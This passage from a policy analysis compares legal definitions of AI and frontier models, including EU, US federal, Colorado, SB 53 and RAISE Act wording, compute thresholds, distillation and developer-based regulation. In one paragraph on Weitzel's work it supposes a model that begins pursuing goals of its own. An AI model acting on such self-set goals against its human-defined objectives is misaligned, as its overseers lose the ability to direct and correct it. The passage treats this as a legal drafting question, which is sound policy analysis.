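| The underlying model | OpenAI | SB 53, the RAISE Act and, for a model on the EU market, Chapter V of the AI Act |
| The medical product | The prescribing company | Federal device law, if the software is a device |
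| The decision about a patient | The prescribing company | Colorado's 2026 act, unless an exemption applies |
| The practice of medicine | The prescribing company and any supervising doctors | State licensing law |

The service's federal classification could also affect the company's duties under state law. If the company persuaded the FDA that its service wasn't a medical device, it could lose Colorado's exemption for such devices, and as a Utah business it wouldn't qualify for the state's exemption for health-care providers. It might then have to give patients an explanation and a human review whenever the software refused them treatment.

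This overlap may not be wasteful, because the two checks cover different risks. A doctor checking acne prescriptions can't tell whether the underlying model can break into a power company, and OpenAI's safety tests won't show that the service prescribes too strong a cream. Both labels are correct, since "narrow" describes the service and "general" describes the model it runs on.

### One model, two products

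In November 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which lacks those safeguards according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026).

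A definition based on training compute treats Fable and Mythos identically because they came from the same training process. This is right for a duty to guard against theft, since a thief who copied the parameters could run the model without Fable's safeguards. It is less suitable for a duty to prevent misuse by customers, because that danger depends on what each product will do and who can get it, and the two products differ a great deal in that respect.

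A capability test on the product alone could be misleading. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its safeguards sent some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. An examiner who asked Fable about hacking might therefore have been testing Opus. The examiner would have needed access without the safeguards to find out what the underlying model could do.

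Version numbers raise a similar problem. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to 5.1 to 5.2 in five months. If a law requires a report for each new model, someone has to decide how much a model must change before it counts as new. A company could release a major change under a minor version number, or file three nearly identical reports.

### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar at Yale, propose avoiding most of these questions by regulating the company. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as one that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. The developer's duties could range from publishing information to undergoing inspections like those at nuclear plants.

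Part of their case is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models that are harmless separately might also be dangerous together, for example if one could carry out complicated plans and the other contained sensitive biological knowledge. They compare AI with banking, where a safe product can suddenly become risky because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. A drug, by contrast, doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time.

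Under their approach, it also wouldn't matter whether Fable 5.2 counted as a new model, because a covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and whenever it made an especially risky decision. They also see a perverse incentive in rules that apply only after a model shows a dangerous ability, because a developer could avoid the rules by not looking for such abilities.

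Ball and Ramakrishnan respond to two objections. The first is that a developer might divide its spending among several subsidiaries to keep each below the limit. They reply, convincingly, that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious with so few frontier developers. The second is that dangerous abilities could spread to companies well behind the frontier, and here they are less confident. They think rules for the largest developers would still be necessary, but admit that they don't have a very good answer for everyone else.

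Distillation makes that second objection more pressing. A company with a few million dollars could train a capable student model on the outputs of a large developer's model and stay far below $1 billion. The large developer's duties would not cover a student model made by an unrelated company. Spending is also an imperfect proxy because a company could waste $1 billion on a mediocre model.

The proposal also has to define AI. Without some limit on what research counts, it would cover a company that spent $1 billion on weather forecasting. The sample wording therefore counts only research meant to produce models that can do "a wide range of intellectual tasks". That excludes forecasting and medical tools, as Ball and Ramakrishnan intended, but it probably also excludes Evo 2 and ESM3. A hazardous biology model from a small non-profit would fall outside the rule because the developer spends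 too little and the model is too narrow.

They also describe a compromise in which a company that trains one large model becomes subject to rules about its wider conduct. SB 53, signed two months after they published, partly works this way, and the FRONTIER Act goes further by also taking a developer's spending into account.

More recent proposals would give the job to a self-regulatory organisation, a body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under government supervision. Under the version described in Lawfare, every frontier developer would have to follow the body's rules, and could appeal first to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites FINRA, the American securities industry's regulator, as an example of one that can keep up with a fast-moving business. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body,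 or that its rules would be stifling. The Lawfare proposal relies on careful governance design to address these concerns. A well-governed body might revise a bad threshold faster than a legislature could, but somebody would still have to decide which companies count as frontier developers and must join.

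## Which definitions separate the two

Even a self-regulatory body would need a rule for which companies must join, so every approach depends on some definition. The table compares seven definitions. It adds three systems to the original four: the DNA model Evo 2, the 32-billion-parameter student model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and an imagined service in which GPT-6 Astra prescribes acne treatments. "In" means that the definition covers the system in at least one ordinary use, before any exemptions. The "9401(3)" column shows the 2020 federal definition at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3).

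| System | EU "AI system" | EU general-purpose model | 9401(3) | Order 14409 | Colorado's ADMT | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis score | Unclear | Out | In | Out | In | Out | Out |
| Mammogram network | In | Out | In | Out | In | Out | Out |
| Google's 2024 flood model | In | Out | In | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| GPT-6 Astra | In | In | In | In | In | In | In |
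| Evo 2 | In | Unclear | In | Out | Unclear | Out | Out |
| DeepSeek's student model | In | In | In | Out | In | Out | Out |
| Prescribing service on GPT-6 Astra | In | Out | In | Out | In | Out | Out |

GPT-6 Astra's last three "in" results outside Colorado are very probable but not certain, because the government keeps one threshold secret and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's training compute. Evo 2's status under Colorado's act is unclear because it depends on whether a clinic uses the model to interpret a particular patient's DNA.

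The EU's definition of "AI system" and the definition in section 9401(3) cover nearly every system in the table, so neither can separate narrow tools from frontier models. Executive Order 14409, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all classify these systems the same way, even though the order relies on hacking ability and the two state laws rely on generality and compute. Most of the systems fall clearly inside or outside all three definitions, so harder cases are needed to show how the definitions differ.

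### Five criteria

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019, later revised to cover the first draft of the EU's AI Act) derives six requirements for a legal definition from the higher law that binds legislators. The EU's principle of proportionality forbids rules that go further than their purpose requires, so a definition must not be over-inclusive. In the United States, a law is invalid if people "must necessarily guess at its meaning", as the Supreme Court put it in 1926, so a definition must be precise. It should also not be under-inclusive, and it should be understandable, practicable and flexible. Schuett judges that existing definitions of AI are over-inclusive, under-inclusive and imprecise, and that they clearly meet only the requirement of flexibility.

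Five criteria cover most of this list and also include ease of avoidance, which Schuett doesn't treat separately. The next table rates each definition for use in a rule about frontier models. This test is unfair to Colorado's definition, which has a different purpose, but it shows how well each definition separates the two kinds of software.

| Definition | Narrow tools wrongly caught | Frontier models missed | Can a developer know in advance? | Easy to avoid? | Durable? |
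|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU "AI system" | Nearly all | None | Usually | No | Yes |
| EU general-purpose model | Few, mostly for speech and images | None so far | Yes, from planned compute | Not for a large language model | Fairly |
| 9401(3) | Nearly all | Possibly some, when they write text | Usually | No | Poorly, since it predates chatbots |
| Order 14409 | None | Those dangerous in ways other than hacking | No | Yes, by declining to take part | Yes, if officials update the tests |
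| Colorado's ADMT | Those used on individuals | All, outside decisions about individuals | Mostly | Hard for deployers | Yes |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None | Distilled and other efficient models | Yes, from planned compute | Fairly | Poorly without amendment |

Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wayne Law Review, 2025) examines 100 definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. About a quarter of the jurisdictions use wording that would cover a sundial, because a sundial is an engineered system that turns one fact (the angle of the sun) into another (the hour). Roughly a third don't define AI at all.

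Weitzel also argues that a broad definition can miss the most worrying systems. Section 9401(3) covers systems that work towards "human-defined objectives", so if a model began pursuing goals of its own, its developer could argue that it was no longer AI under the law. Weitzel thinks the EU's "explicit or implicit objectives" has the same flaw. The developer's argument would probably fail in court, because the US definition covers a system that *can* make decisions for human-defined objectives, and a model doesn't lose that ability by pursuing other goals. Still, the wording is easy to fix. The US standards agency NIST used "a given set of objectives" when it adapted the same wording for its risk framework.

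In another of Weitzel's examples, software for hiring outdoor workers uses a weather app to estimate how many people an employer needs each day. Hiring is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, and the Act doesn't say where one "system" ends and the next begins. A regulator could therefore treat the weather app as part of a high-risk system, even if its developer had never heard of the hiring software. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's general-purpose definition largely avoid this problem because they cover models, and a model is a particular set of parameters.

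Executive Order 14409 makes it hardest to know in advance which models it covers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the order leaves "advanced cyber capabilities" undefined, so the classified process will determine what the term means. The think tank IAPS adds that the order does not list the factors that will decide whether a model qualifies.

A compute threshold is much easier to plan for, which also makes it easier to avoid. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand an existing model, or use more computation when people run the finished model. Developers already do all of these to save money, so a company could avoid the law without trying to. Colorado's definition is harder to escape because it depends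 on what the employer or lender does with the output. Colorado's 2026 act also voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of the technology, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

Compute thresholds also become outdated quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, and describes a recommendation to raise the EU's systemic-risk threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so at that pace the change would offset around 20 months of growth. The paper doesn't recommend an automatic formula for adjusting the threshold, but it notes that the AI Act doesn't contain one.

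### Generality with a threshold, or without

A frontier rule may work best if it requires both generality and a trigger, such as size or a dangerous ability. SB 53 is the obvious example. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes SB 53's frontier definition as a parent class (foundation models) plus a "capability threshold", although the threshold actually measures compute.

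Five cases test the hypothesis. Two are imaginary: the frontier-scale storm model and a DNA model trained with as much compute. The DNA model could help someone design a more harmful virus.

| Case | Should a frontier rule cover it? | Generality alone | Over 10²⁶ operations alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An ordinary small chatbot | No | **Covered** | Not covered | Not covered |
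| The storm model | No | Not covered | **Covered** | Not covered |
| A distilled model with a frontier model's abilities | Yes | Covered | **Not covered** | **Not covered** |
| The DNA model | Yes | **Not covered** | Covered | **Not covered** |

Each test misclassifies two cases (in bold). Adding a condition to a definition can only narrow it, so requiring both generality and size excludes harmless systems from the law but can't bring in dangerous ones. Both of the combined test's errors are models it should cover but doesn't.

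Counting cases isn't quite fair, however, because some are much more common than others. Small chatbots are so numerous that generality alone would be a very poor basis for imposing heavy duties, and the combined test is clearly better. The combined test has no known practical advantage over compute alone today, because nobody is known to have trained a specialised model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

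If the training compute of narrow models doubled every six months, as it has for frontier models, Google's 2024 flood model would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 years, the mammogram network in about ten, and Evo 2 in less than three. The generality requirement is meant to protect harmless forecasting tools, but the first large model it exempts may well be a biological one.

The hypothesis fails when a definition tests for a dangerous ability. Suppose officials tested whether a model could design a more harmful virus. The storm model could not, so it would stay outside the law even without a generality requirement. The requirement would exempt only specialised models that could design such a virus, which are the models the test is supposed to find. A generality requirement should therefore accompany a size threshold, where it corrects for a crude measure, but not a direct test of danger.

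The remaining gaps need a separate remedy, such as extending the EU's power to add individual models so that it covers specialised ones. A lower threshold for biological models would help with the DNA model but not the distilled one.

Schuett doubts that anyone can define an advanced system's generality precisely enough for a court, and would rather name particular abilities, such as a system's ability to improve itself repeatedly. "Generality of output" in SB 53 is vague in this way, since it leaves some doubt about whether a weather model with several uses qualifies. But the compute threshold makes this vagueness much more tolerable, because only the few companies above it ever have to argue about what "generality" means.

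*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes defining frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of tests. This threshold would move as models improve, without anyone having to update a number, and it would cover a distilled model with high scores. But a developer can't be sure of a model's status until it knows how well its competitors' models perform, and a model leaves the category when better ones appear, even though it is as dangerous as before. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that the definition could also miss a system trained on unusual data that is dangerous in one area but scores poorly on general tests.

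No trigger is good on every criterion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the expert group Governor Newsom convened after his veto, describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. Because some errors will remain, Weitzel recommends an over-inclusive definition where missing a system could be disastrous, as with autonomous weapons, and an under-inclusive one where the stakes are low, as with telemarketing.

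By that standard, California and New York probably should have risked covering too many models rather than too few. Their laws are about catastrophes, and the basic duties are a short report and notice of serious incidents. Complying unnecessarily would take some of a small company's staff time, but leaving a dangerous distilled model outside the law could do the public much more harm. Covering too few models would be easier to justify if the laws required licences, or if including smaller models meant covering thousands of them.

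### Why broad definitions persist

Copying may be one reason legislators keep using broad definitions that do little to separate narrow prediction tools from frontier models. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a study by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, looked for copied language in 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions that members of Congress and state legislators introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. The researchers selected the bills by keyword and excluded budget bills and bills from Puerto Rico, which are generally in Spanish.

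They compared the bills with three "model bills", templates that outside groups write for legislators to adapt. One reportedly came from Workday, a company that makes human-resources software. The others came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). The method had three steps:

1. Software split every text into sentences and kept those of at least ten words.
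2. It scored how closely each sentence in a model bill matched the sentences in each real bill, based on how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other.
3. The researchers called a bill "highly similar" to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences scored 80% or more.

Twelve bills matched the Lawyers' Committee template, nine matched Workday's and four matched ALEC's. The closest match was the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress that follows the Lawyers' Committee text almost sentence by sentence but omits the part on data security. Matches with Workday's template peaked in 2024 and then fell, possibly because journalists had reported on the company's role.

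That makes 25 bills at most, or 1.4% of the total, but the study measured the reuse of whole bills from three templates. A definition of AI is usually only a sentence or two long, so a bill that copied only its definition could never reach ten matching sentences. A bill that defined AI by citing section 9401(3) would contain no copied wording. Applying the same method only to definitions would be a much better test of how often bills copy them.

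More direct evidence comes from *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the Aspen Institute's technology programme. Based on interviews with legislative staff, it concludes that definitions were often "reused wholesale, lightly modified, or combined". It traces nearly all of today's legal definitions to four sources: a US defence act of 2018, the OECD's recommendation, a 2019 bill on automated decisions, and the EU's wording on general-purpose models. Weitzel's survey shows the same reuse internationally. The OECD's phrase "human-defined objectives" appears in documents from Australia, Chile, Peru and the White House, and the wording that later replaced it appears in the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047.

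Copying a definition from another law can be reasonable, because a company that operates in several places would much rather deal with one definition than with five slightly different ones. But a definition written for one purpose can end up being used for another.

The 2018 defence act shows why the original purpose often favoured breadth. It has five alternative definitions of AI, one of which covers any "set of techniques, including machine learning" that approximates a cognitive task. Mark Dalton, who wrote the handbook's entry on the act, explains that it gave the military branches, defence agencies and contractors a common vocabulary for planning and buying software. It also helped justify billions of dollars of spending. An overly broad definition does little harm for these purposes. If it covers a logistic regression, the worst result is probably that someone counts the regression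 as AI spending, whereas an office might have trouble buying a useful new technique that the definition left out.

Broad wording also lets legislators avoid technical choices, such as whether regression counts as AI or how general a general-purpose model must be. Some scholars defend this because courts routinely handle vague terms. Schuett replies that "AI" is vaguer than most, and that leaving it to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. In the meantime, developers have to guess what the term covers. There is good reason to accept some of that uncertainty in a fast-changing field, where Weitzel thinks agencies and courts may react faster than legislatures. But that reason is weaker for an old technique like regression, which was not going to change while the EU debated its AI Act.

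### A broad scope with narrow duties

A broad definition of AI doesn't have to burden narrow tools if other definitions determine who has duties. Schuett called the definition of AI in the EU's 2021 proposal an "empty shell". The proposal's scope depended on a list of techniques in one annex and a list of high-risk uses in another, so the term "AI" served mainly for communication.

The final EU AI Act dropped the list of techniques and relied on the word "infers" instead. The general wording of the definition therefore now sets some limit on what counts as AI, which has led to disagreement over whether regression qualifies.

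Schuett also wanted the EU to treat simple statistics more leniently than machine learning, arguing that a recruiting system based on simple statistics would pose smaller risks. Epic's first sepsis score is a good reason to doubt this, because it used a simple method and performed poorly. It would have faced stricter rules if systems were sorted by use, but might have avoided them if systems were sorted by technique.

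The strongest argument for a broad scope is that it makes mistakes easier to correct. Legislators can add a use to a list or change a threshold without redefining AI. Agencies can also use the same terms in research, purchasing and regulation. SB 53's layered definitions work this way.

Layered definitions cause their own problems, because a single bill can contain dozens of definitions that refer to one another. Pham and colleagues mapped such definitions as a network, with an arrow from each term to the terms it relies on, and searched for loops. They found three definitions in the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 that depend on each other in a circle. Some circular definitions need only a small clarification, but others can create a loophole.

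The more serious danger is that someone will copy the broad scope definition without the narrow duty definitions that make it safe. Adams and colleagues warn that copying a definition may drop the companion terms that limited it. This happened with the House moratorium of 2025.

### Not defining AI at all

Nicholas Garcia, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge and one of the handbook's editors, closes it with an essay called "When Not to Define AI". Garcia argues that many laws prompted by AI don't need to mention it. Discrimination, unsafe products and deception are older than AI, and a law can prohibit them whatever tools people use. If terms such as "deployer" and "consequential decision" largely determine what a law covers, they may be enough by themselves.

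Garcia also argues that laws written around existing technology may not last. Early US telecommunications law assumed telephone calls over dedicated circuits, so regulators later had trouble classifying data networks that send information in packets. Early internet copyright law assumed a central company that could take down infringing files, which suited large platforms much better than networks where users share files directly. Legislators did not intend to favour one design in either case.

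This approach works well for narrow tools. If a state made hospitals validate every method of predicting sepsis, nobody would have to decide whether regression is AI, and a hospital couldn't escape the rule by switching to an older technique. Colorado's 2026 act mostly takes this approach, although it still defines a technology.

A technology-neutral approach is much less convincing for frontier models. A neutral law could punish anyone who gives expert help with a biological weapon, but only after they had given it. SB 53 requires developers to assess risks and publish their precautions beforehand, so it has to identify those developers while their models are still in training. A neutral version of that duty would have to cover everyone whose product could conceivably help, including publishers of chemistry textbooks.

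Garcia accepts that some laws need a definition. A law that regulated any computation above 10²⁶ operations, without mentioning "artificial intelligence", could also cover climate simulations. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would pass that threshold after running one for a little over three years. To exclude such simulations, drafters would have to specify that the computation must train a model and that the model must be able to do many different things, which would amount to defining a frontier model.
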